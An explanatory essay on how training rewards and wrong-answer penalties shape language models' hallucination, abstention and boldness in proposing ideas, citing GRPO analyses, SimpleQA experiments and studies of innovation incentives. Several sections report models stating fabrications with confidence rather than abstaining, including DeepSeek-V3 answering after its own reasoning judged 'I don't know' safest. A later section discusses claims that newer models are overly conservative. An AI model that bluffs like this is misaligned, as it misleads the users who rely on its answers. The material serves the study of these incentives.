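# How training rewards shape an AI model's willingness to propose risky new ideas

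## How a reward sets the price of being wrong

When a language model does not know an answer, it can guess or admit that it does not know. When asked for a research idea, it can offer one that will almost certainly work but matter little, or one that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. Its choice depends partly on how training scores success, failure and not answering. Some researchers hold that training penalises mistakes too lightly, so models bluff. Others expect heavier penalties to make models timid, or blame the averaging of rewards, or think that training can produce both boldness and honesty. A simple calculation makes the dispute easier to follow, because the same penalty can change a model's behaviour a great deal or not at all, depending on the model's alternatives.

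### Where the points come from

Developers train a language model in two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a large pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B, had to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with governors, senators and scraps of web pages. A model that had also gone through post-training gave a tidy two-sentence answer.

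Post-training includes some imitation of good answers, but much of it uses rewards. A reward is a number assigned to an output, and training makes outputs with high numbers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the number comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program assigns the number, for example by comparing a final answer with a reference or running tests on code. Lambert and colleagues coined the term RLVR in late 2024, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made the method famous soon afterwards with its R1 model. Reinforcement learning on R1 took about 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining, and reinforcement learning's share of training has grown since. Several recipes from 2026 use heavy reinforcement learning to train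 multiple specialist models, then merge their skills into one model.

Lambert describes the aim of training as maximising the expected reward, which is the average reward across the outputs the model would produce. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward if the model drifts too far from the starting model.

A raw score of 1 means little on a question that the model always gets right. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that instead compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The model answers each prompt many times (64 in that paper), and a grader scores each answer. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. This gives the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive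 advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A popular variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but skips the division.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, analysed the case where every answer is either right or wrong. The update points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, and in standard GRPO its size depends on how evenly the group splits. With eight attempts, the update is largest when four succeed and four fail, and it is zero when all eight succeed or all eight fail. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, they estimated that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous. GRPO learns only from differences between answers in the same group, so the effect of a penalty depends on those differences.

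### When an answer is worth giving

A model's risk appetite is its readiness to give an answer or propose an idea that it has reason to think may fail. When a question has a right answer but the model is unsure of it, the model can answer anyway or abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". When the task is to propose ideas, the alternative to an idea that will probably fail is usually a safer idea. This section begins with questions because their arithmetic is simplest.

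Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the chance of being right is p, an answer earns p − (1 − p)λ on average. That beats the zero for abstaining when p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, or in other words when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) use this reward directly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and describe λ as adjustable, high for medical diagnosis and low for homework help. They interpret λ as covering both the harm an error does and the effort of checking for one.

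| Wrong-answer penalty λ | Answer threshold | Average points from answering with a 70% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −2.30 |
| 20 | 0.95 | −5.30 |

The top row is ordinary RLVR. With no penalty, guessing scores better on average than not answering if the model has any chance of being right, and no worse if it has none. As the penalty grows, the threshold rises quickly at first and then levels off. Doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 raises the threshold only from 0.91 to 0.95.

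Chow published this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits that work with the cost-based approach to classifiers that may refuse to answer. In the version in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty is 1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct label and c for a refusal. The best classifier refuses whenever its most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less. Setting c = 1/(1 + λ) gives the threshold above.

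In a worked case in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, which corresponds to a λ of 4, and the classifier should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.8. It should answer whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so it needs to determine only whether the probability exceeds 0.8, not its exact value.

The threshold only helps a model that is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence agrees with how often it is right. If a model acts as if it were right 60% of the time when the true figure is 40%, then with λ at 1 it will answer and lose an average of 0.2 points per question. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their own reward in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, noting that it creates an incentive but does not give the model the self-knowledge to act on it.

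Their reward also looks different at first sight. The designer picks a threshold τ, and a correct answer then earns 1 − τ while a wrong one loses τ. At τ = 0.85 that is a gain of 0.15 against a loss of 0.85, which seems far harsher than "+1 or −λ". Divide both by 0.15 and it turns out to be a λ of about 5.7. Published penalties are hard to compare until someone has put them on one scale. Terven and colleagues also track coverage, the share of questions that a model answers at all, since a model that declines everything makes no mistakes and is of no use. (Some rewards score a confidence that the model states along with its answer, which changes the calculation.)

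### A penalty with nowhere to retreat

If the prompt does not allow "I don't know", or the grader counts it as wrong, every output is either right or wrong. In that case, a bigger penalty for wrong answers does not make a model trained with GRPO more careful.

Let m be the share of right answers in a group. The mean reward is m − (1 − m)λ. Subtracting it leaves

- (1 − m)(1 + λ) for each right answer, and
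- −m(1 + λ) for each wrong one.

The penalty appears only in the factor 1 + λ, which is the same on both lines. Raising λ from 0 to 1 doubles every advantage without changing the direction of the update, much as a higher learning rate would. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which has also grown by a factor of 1 + λ, so the penalty cancels out.

*Shop-R1* (2025), a paper on simulating online shoppers, gives the example of a group with one success and three failures. Whether the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0 or 1, −1, −1 and −1, the success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure about −0.57. *SetGRPO* (2026) made a similar check on frozen sets of responses, shifting and stretching the rewards in four ways, and found no systematic change in the training coefficients.

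*ViRA* (2026) states a stronger form of the result, in which each group of answers may have its own scale. So a developer could subtract ten points for errors on medical questions and one point for errors on trivia, and standard GRPO would train the same model as it would with equal penalties, as long as the model could not abstain. Without the division by the standard deviation, the medical questions would weigh more in training. That might make the model better at medicine, but not more hesitant to answer medical questions, because it would still have no way to abstain.

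*DAPO* (2025) is a well-known open training system that brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 50% on a hard American mathematics competition. It gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Replacing the −1 with 0 would have produced the same advantages.

The gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers does matter in two cases, though neither effect is caution in the ordinary sense. *DAPO* also subtracts up to one point for overlong answers, so some of its groups contain more than two levels of reward, and in those groups the gap matters relative to the length penalty. When training also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, a larger penalty for wrong answers can outweigh the drift penalty in a version of GRPO that only centres the rewards, so the model may drift further.

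The penalty starts to matter once the model can again abstain for 0 points. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on teaching models to abstain, gives the group's mean score when a wrong answer loses 1 point as the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size of the group. An abstention therefore scores above the mean whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. For any other penalty λ, it scores above the mean when λ times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of right ones. This happens when the success rate among attempted answers is below λ/(1 + λ), which is Chow's threshold. The comparison requires only counting right and wrong answers, not estimating p.

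Here is a group of eight with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, with the rewards centred on the mean:

| λ | Group mean | Advantage, right answer | Advantage, wrong answer | Advantage, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.25 | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the algorithm discourages abstentions and wrong answers equally, but with a penalty of 1 it reinforces abstentions. It still reinforces right answers most strongly, so the model also learns to solve the problem, which competes with learning to abstain.

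The change is clearest on very hard questions. If a group has seven wrong answers and one abstention, then with λ at 0 all eight outputs score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With λ at 1, the abstention has an advantage of +0.875, so training favours abstaining. On a question that a model gets right one time in twenty, eight attempts will all fail about two thirds of the time. When such a group includes both wrong answers and abstentions, the penalty trains the model to abstain, and it does so on the questions where the model has had the fewest correct answers to learn from.

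*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) treats the general case, in which a model can take a sure payoff b or make an attempt that pays r with probability p and otherwise nothing. In any group that contains both choices, mean-centred GRPO on average favours the attempt when pr is greater than b, and the sure payoff when pr is smaller. Abstention fits this form once λ is added to each of its payoffs, which are +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The break-even penalty is then p/(1 − p). One of the paper's small models gets 70.1% of its grade-school mathematics problems right when it answers, so its break-even penalty is about 2.3. If that model could not tell which questions it was more likely to get right, it would score best at any higher penalty by never answering.

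Standard GRPO also divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which moves the break-even point described above by an amount that depends on the group size and on how success rates vary between questions. The formula λ/(1 + λ) is therefore exact for the version of GRPO that only centres the rewards, and approximate for the standard version.

The reward for abstaining also changes the advantage of the other outputs in a group, because they are all compared with the same mean reward. *TIAR* describes a trial in which abstention earned more on questions that the model usually failed. This raised the group mean on those questions, which shrank the advantage of the right answers. Compared with the version that gave abstention a flat reward of 0, accuracy fell by 0.76%, while the paper's measure of how well the model abstained rose by 0.15%.

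### Bold ideas and safe ones

With ideas, the safer option is rarely silence. A model that does not propose the surprising experiment will propose a dull one. Say that a bold idea succeeds with probability p and is then worth V points, that it costs λ when it fails, and that a safe idea reliably pays s. The bold idea earns more on average when

pV − (1 − p)λ > s.

Setting V to 1 and s to 0 recovers the rule for answering questions. Suppose a bold idea has a one in ten chance of working and a safe idea is worth 0.3 points. With no penalty for failure, the bold idea is the better choice only if it is worth more than 3 points when it works, ten times the safe one. A penalty of 1 point quadruples that threshold to 12, even though the idea itself is just as good.

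The penalty weighs most on the longest shots. Each extra point of λ raises the required V by (1 − p)/p, which is the number of failures to expect for each success:

| λ | V needed at p = 0.5 | V needed at p = 0.1 | V needed at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 3 | 30 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 12 | 129 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 93 | 1,020 |

The safe idea is worth 0.3 throughout. A penalty that hardly matters for a proposal with a 50% chance of success can rule out one with a 1% chance. That may be right if failures use up laboratory time or mislead whoever acts on them. But if failures do little harm, a λ of 1 strongly discourages unlikely ideas for almost no benefit.

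The example slightly favors the safe idea by treating it as certain to work. Suppose instead that it works nine times in ten and is worth a third of a point when it does. It still averages 0.3 with no penalty, but a λ of 1 lowers that to 0.2, because safe ideas are also penalized when they fail, though they fail much less often. The bold idea then needs to be worth 11 instead of 12 to match it.

A bigger difficulty is the size of V. The usual RLVR grader gives 1 point to anything that passes, so a proposal that would change a field scores the same as a routine one. If V is 1, an idea with a one-in-ten chance of passing averages 0.1 points, less than the safe option's 0.3, even without a penalty. If the grader can only pass or fail ideas, whether safe or bold, the two-outcome argument applies again. An idea that passes 90% of the time beats one that passes 10% of the time by 0.8(1 + λ) points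 on average, which is positive at every λ, including zero. Removing the penalty from such a grader would therefore not make a model bolder. To do that, the grader would have to give more points for more important successes.

A model can be cautious because of the payoffs, even if it doesn't dislike risk. A system that maximises its average reward is risk-neutral in points. With no penalty, it is indifferent between a sure 0.3 and a one-in-ten chance of 3, whereas a cautious person would take the sure 0.3. (Objectives that give extra weight to the best output in a set are an exception.) Two risk-neutral models with the same knowledge should therefore behave differently if one was trained with λ at 0 and the other with λ at 1. When an idea has a one-in-ten chance of success and is worth between 3 and 12 points, the first model should propose it and the second should take the sure 0.3.

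## The case for punishing confident errors more

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech compare language models to students in a hard exam, who guess because a blank answer earns nothing. They call the resulting errors hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. In May 2026, *Nature* published a revised version titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which adds a new experiment. Both versions argue that pretraining makes such falsehoods likely, and that the usual way of grading models gives developers little reason to get rid of them.

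### Why a model makes up a birthday

Pretraining would lead a model to state falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true. The text states people's birthdays, so a model that imitates it well will state birthdays too, including those of people it has never read about. The model has learned the format of a birthday, but no pattern connects a person's name with a date, so it has to guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

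To estimate how often this happens, the proof uses Alan Turing's method of counting the facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear once, then about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will belong to people whose birthdays were not in the training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These need not be the birthdays that appeared once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a model that memorises every birthday in its training text, including those that appear only once. For everybody else, it either says that it does not know, as often as the text does, or picks a date at random. Its error rate is still close to the share of birthdays that appear once, because that share measures how much the text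 leaves out.

A more general theorem covers other kinds of error. It relates writing true statements to an easier task, sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the sorting: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem says that

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that cut-off. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny. A model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones must therefore write false ones, unless δ is large, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never err, but it would imitate the text very badly. For this reason Kalai and colleagues consider hallucination inevitable only in models that have had pretraining alone. A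 database of answers joined to a calculator, which declines every other question, never hallucinates.

The theory explains why models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns, or misplace capital cities, because the training text repeats their locations many times. It explains less well why models have often invented references to books and articles, which also recur across web pages and CVs. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles, which would be a separate cause of error that the count of facts appearing only once does not capture.

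The argument so far concerns claims that already have a truth value, and new ideas fit it awkwardly. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything the source of the training text might contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is a correct discovery. The 2025 theory instead divides statements into valid ones and errors, so a statement can be valid even if nobody has written it down.

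### Why a guess beats a blank

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something. But most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so they reward guessing, just as training does when λ is 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that on every such test, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer key, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

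"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These include SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies out of ten. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user, which could include an honest "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors.

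Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that makes far more errors. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The second, GPT-5-mini, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini leads by 4.6 points, but it makes 56 more errors per hundred questions. If each correct answer earned one point, deducting a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead, so the penalty does not always need to be harsh to change the ranking.

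It is harder to show that scoreboards change how models behave. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use these scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so a headline metric works like a reward even if no training run uses it. That is plausible, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually does train on the same 1-or-0 score. But neither version of the paper reports training a model under a different scoreboard to see what changes, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

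### Putting the penalty in the question

OpenAI calls the fix straightforward: penalise confident errors more than uncertainty, and give partial credit for admitting doubt. The researchers add that the model should know the penalty. In their scheme each question comes with an instruction to answer only above some confidence t, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. This is the answer threshold worked backwards, from the confidence wanted to the penalty that produces it. A t of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, 0.75 needs 3 and 0.9 needs 9. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for 0.75, which is a slip.)

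The *Nature* version calls a question with stated scoring "open rubric". It mostly uses an equivalent rule in which errors score zero and abstaining earns a fraction t of full credit, since 75% credit for a blank is easier to understand than a 3-point penalty for an error. Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long had stated penalties for wrong answers.

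Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because some errors do much more harm than others. A made-up load limit for a lift usually does more damage than a made-up expansion of an acronym. If the penalty is hidden, a model that suits one examiner will lose points with another. If the question includes the penalty, the same model can do best at every level, guessing freely when the confidence threshold t is 0 and withholding uncertain answers when t is 0.9. The proposal therefore calls for caution only when the stated penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues also want to revise the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests would outweigh the existing ones.

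Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would change developers' incentives by checking whether a simple remedy for hallucination raised or lowered a model's score. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if they don't, it abstains. In February 2026 the researchers tried this with four models on all of SimpleQA. The table gives the average score per question, first without the remedy and then with it.

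| Model | Hidden rubric, λ = 0 | Hidden rubric, λ = 1 | Open rubric, λ = 0 | Open rubric, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

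The first column of scores shows ordinary accuracy. The remedy lowers accuracy for every model, so a developer who judges by accuracy would reject it, even though it cuts errors by a third or more. With an open rubric, the remedy raises every score.

The open-rubric column for λ = 0 makes the proposal look slightly better than it is, though. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so in that case the researchers instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column show the benefit of a second attempt, not of caution.

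The models adjusted to the penalty for wrong answers, but not enough. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the remedy rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still averaged below zero without the remedy, so each would have scored better by declining every question.

### Eleven models and a hundred-point fine

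Mohamadi and colleagues found an even weaker reaction in an older set of models. They tested five models first released in 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3) and six from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 17B, Qwen 3 235B and Kimi K2). The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Every prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply. In four of the five conditions, the prompt also included a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and an instruction to maximise expected reward.

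The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong. On MedQA, no model abstained in about 70,000 answers, though error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 100 points per wrong answer, even a model with a 6% error rate would lose about 5 points per question on average, while a model that declined every question would have lost nothing.

Some models answered even when their reasoning seemed to identify the problem. On an ambiguous question about two people's salaries, with a penalty of 5 points, DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then answered 99,076.92, which was wrong.

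The results on GPQA were different. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions with no stated fine and on 20.8% with a fine of 100, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override what training has rewarded, and that the penalty belongs in training. But their GPQA results, and those of the four newer models on SimpleQA, suggest that a stated penalty does have some effect, mainly on questions that models often get wrong. It is hard to say how much of the difference between the two studies comes from harder questions and how much from newer models. The wording also differed, since the prompts in one study mostly offered credit for abstaining and those in the other threatened a fine. Still, with a fine of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, and no model in either study came near that level of caution.

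### How often current models guess

More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the firm's test of factual knowledge, which now has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

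That was the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra when Artificial Analysis tested it in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 was at 50% in October. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October edition of the test, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. A year earlier, *AA-Omniscience* listed GPT-5 at 81% and Grok 4 at 64%, but comparisons across the year are rough because the October edition dropped questions that had become too easy.

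A low rate doesn't prove that a model is useful. In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A high rate doesn't prove that a model is bluffing either, because honest mistakes count the same as wrong guesses. If a well-calibrated model gives ten answers and is 90% sure of each, one will be wrong on average.

The firm's net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is equivalent to a λ of 1. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48. Together with the hallucination rates, those scores imply that Carbon gets about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus gets about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus ranks higher on accuracy alone, but Carbon overtakes it when the penalty for each error exceeds about half a point.

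Leaderboards have also begun to change in the way Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now bases 10% of the firm's headline index on accuracy on this test and another 5% on avoiding wrong answers. With those weights, an extra guess helps a model only if the guess's chance of being right exceeds 1/(3 − 2a − h), where a is the model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate. For Gemini 4 Carbon the threshold is about 58%, whereas scoring accuracy alone would reward any guess. Several other parts of the index, including a version of Humanity's Last Exam, still give no credit for declining to answer.

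The theory doesn't fully explain the spread between companies, since developers compete on much the same leaderboards, yet the rates run from 4% to 59%. Google's models have also changed quickly. The Decoder reported in *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points below Gemini 3 Pro's. Leaderboards may well encourage guessing, but developers evidently still have a lot of room to train against it.

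### What refusing costs

The obvious objection is that a refusal can hurt too. Someone who needs an answer now gets nothing from "I don't know", and scoring it at 0 hides that loss. The rule can take the loss into account. If declining costs c points, answering pays when

p > (λ − c) / (1 + λ).

When the penalty for an error (λ) is 1, raising the penalty for declining (c) from 0 to 0.5 lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 25%. If the two penalties are equal, the model should always answer.

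Results from GPT-5-mini give a rough idea of how much a cautious model withholds. Under the ordinary SimpleQA prompt, it declined 63.2% of the questions. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers earned credit, it answered nearly everything. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so withholding them makes sense if an error does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

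The two-answer remedy loses more right answers. With the rubric hidden, Grok 4 gave 13 fewer right answers and 32 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. That trade is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.4 points. A user who can check a name in seconds might reasonably prefer the guesses.

Real users also seldom say how sure they want a model to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that handles stated penalties well would therefore still have to work out the stakes itself in ordinary use. Their scoring, which they call deliberately simple, sorts every reply into correct, incorrect or abstaining. It has no separate category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912, but check", which may often be the most useful reply an unsure model can give.

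## The case that penalties make models timid

Heavier penalties for confident errors may have a cost of their own. If a failed idea loses more points than a novel success earns, training could teach a model to offer only ideas that it is nearly sure of. The formula for bold and safe ideas shows how heavy the penalty would have to be. Solved for the chance of success, it makes a bold idea the better choice when

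p > (s + λ) / (V + λ),

where V is again the bold idea's value if it works, s the safe idea's value and λ the penalty for failure. If λ equals V and the alternative is worth nothing, the idea needs an even chance of working. A penalty larger than the prize therefore rules out every idea that is likelier to fail than to succeed. For a model to hold out for 90% confidence, the penalty would have to be nine times the prize, or six times if the safe alternative reliably earned 30% of it.

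A bigger prize lowers the bar, so the thesis fits best where a grader penalises failures and pays every success the same.

### Two essays on cautious models

*Universities Need to be Bolder* (Hollis Robbins, 2026) comes closest to stating the thesis. Robbins, a former university dean, argues that paying customers and AI companies' safety teams both want dependable models, so engineers try to stop models from saying anything they cannot back up. In Robbins's view, this suppresses new ideas along with wrong ones. When Robbins pushed Claude Fable 5.2 for something that nobody was looking for, it suggested studying the fibres in centuries-old rag paper for evidence about trade routes, which turned out to be an old question. Robbins accepts that models solve hard mathematical problems, but points out that people had already posed them.

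The essay lists twenty mechanisms that inhibit discovery, and the first two, the choice of training text and the construction of the model's vocabulary, operate before any reward does. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2026), which Robbins published five days earlier, blames the practice of rewarding models for meeting criteria fixed in advance. A mathematics grader checks the final answer, and a rubric lists what a good reply should contain, so an interesting departure from the expected answer or the rubric earns nothing. That would make a model conventional even with λ at 0, because the problem is how success is defined, not the penalty for failure.

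Robbins's own evidence is mostly personal experience. Robbins finds that newer models seem more "conservative" and more often call a claim overstated or ask for evidence. Some of those claims are about university practices that Robbins saw as a dean and that rarely appear in print. A model that asks for evidence of them may be timid, or it may be sensibly criticizing a claim it cannot check. One of the models Robbins uses, OpenAI's Astra, often gives a wrong answer to a factual question when it could have declined to answer. A model could guess recklessly at facts and still propose only conventional ideas, but a heavy penalty on errors in general would not explain both.

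*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* (August 2026) attributes a similar mixture to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This training may narrow the range of ideas a model produces. It may also teach the model to stop admitting uncertainty, because "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. The essay's example is OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1.

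Only the narrowing resembles timidity. We would expect the overconfidence when training penalizes errors no more than abstentions, and the usual proposal for correcting it is a heavier penalty on errors. If RLVR without an extra penalty does produce models with few ideas and too much confidence in them, something other than that penalty must be causing the narrowing.

The essay is also tentative about the narrowing. Most measurements compare wording, so they may not distinguish a model that has fewer ideas from one that phrases the same ideas in fewer ways. Some of the lost variety is bad answers, and some is lost before RLVR begins. The essay proposes saving snapshots of a model before and after each kind of training and comparing them on open-ended work. Its author knew of nobody who had done this.

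### Why tolerating failure helps people explore

Economists have made a more careful version of this argument about human workers. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, starts with a worker who chooses between two methods in each of two periods. The conventional method has a known success rate. The new method is less likely to work at first, but one success would be good evidence that it is the better method. A worker who explores tries the new method first, then keeps it if it succeeds and returns to the conventional one if it fails.

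Suppose the conventional method works half the time, and one success would raise the new method's expected success rate to 70%. Over two periods, trying the new method first produces more expected successes if it has at least a 42% chance of working at the first attempt. The worker can accept odds below 50% because the first attempt also helps them choose a method for the second period.

Punishing every failure more heavily does not change the 42% chance of success that the new method needs. The conventional method can fail too, so the payoffs for success and failure both cancel out of Manso's condition. A uniform penalty cancels out of GRPO for much the same reason when the model cannot abstain. The 42% threshold does depend on the time horizon. It rises to 44% if the worker loses the job after a first failure, and to 50% if only the first period counts.

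Manso's case for tolerating failure comes from adding to the model an employer who cannot see what the worker does. Both methods require effort, and the worker can also shirk. The employer can vary the pay but cannot fine the worker. The cheapest contract that produces exploration pays nothing for an early success, because the conventional method produces those more often, and pays well for two successes in a row. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may also pay for an early failure, because failure is then better evidence than success that the worker tried something new. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. Manso's worker is neutral about risk, as average-reward training is, so these results don't depend on a fear of losses.

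Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the idea with a computer game about running a lemonade stand. Players began with a letter in which the previous manager described a decent recipe for a stand in the business district. The best site was near a school, but it needed a different recipe and a lower price, so a player who moved there would probably do badly at first. The game lasted 20 rounds, and each of the 144 players worked under one of three pay schemes.

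| Pay scheme | Players who ended at the best site |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |

Two more groups played under the third scheme, but with the threat that the game would end after ten rounds if profits were too low. Only 45% of the first group found the best site. In the second group, where players would be compensated if they lost their stand, 65% found it.

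Players on a fixed wage lost no pay for failing, yet they did worse than players under the third scheme, who could fail early and profit later. The fixed-wage players explored a good deal but less systematically. Only 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% under the third scheme. Removing the penalty for failure helped, but it helped more when combined with a reward for eventual success.

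Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, ask why scientists would put up with incentives that discourage risk. In their model, a scientist chooses how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt. Colleagues see only the results, so when a project yields nothing publishable, they can't tell whether the project was risky or the scientist was lazy. To encourage hard work, the community has to reward publication, which makes risky projects less attractive.

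In their numerical example, a scientist working at full effort on a project of risk r has a probability of 1 − r of getting a publishable result, worth r on average. Expected output is r(1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 when r is one half. Under the rewards that scientists would choose for themselves, expected output is about 0.203, nearly a fifth less, because scientists take less risk and work less hard. If colleagues could observe effort, scientists would take the most productive level of risk, even if the risk stayed hidden.

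### What happens to risky grants

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) looked for such a penalty in 103,164 funding cycles of the main research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from 1980 to 2015. The NIH renewed 45.2% of them. The researchers used the papers each grant produced to measure its risk in four ways. They compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, controlling for features of the scientist, institution and grant.

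| Measure | What counts as risky | Difference in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | −9.5 points |
| Disruption | A paper that later work cites without citing its sources | −11.1 points |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics that are new to the scientist | −6.9 points |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics that other funded scientists in the area are not studying | −4.0 points |

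By contrast, the NIH was more likely to renew novel grants, and the increase was about as large as the decrease for risky ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted a grant as novel if its papers combined topics that had first appeared together in the medical literature within the previous three years. So reviewers can like new ideas and still mark down risky ones, a distinction that also matters when people rate ideas from AI.

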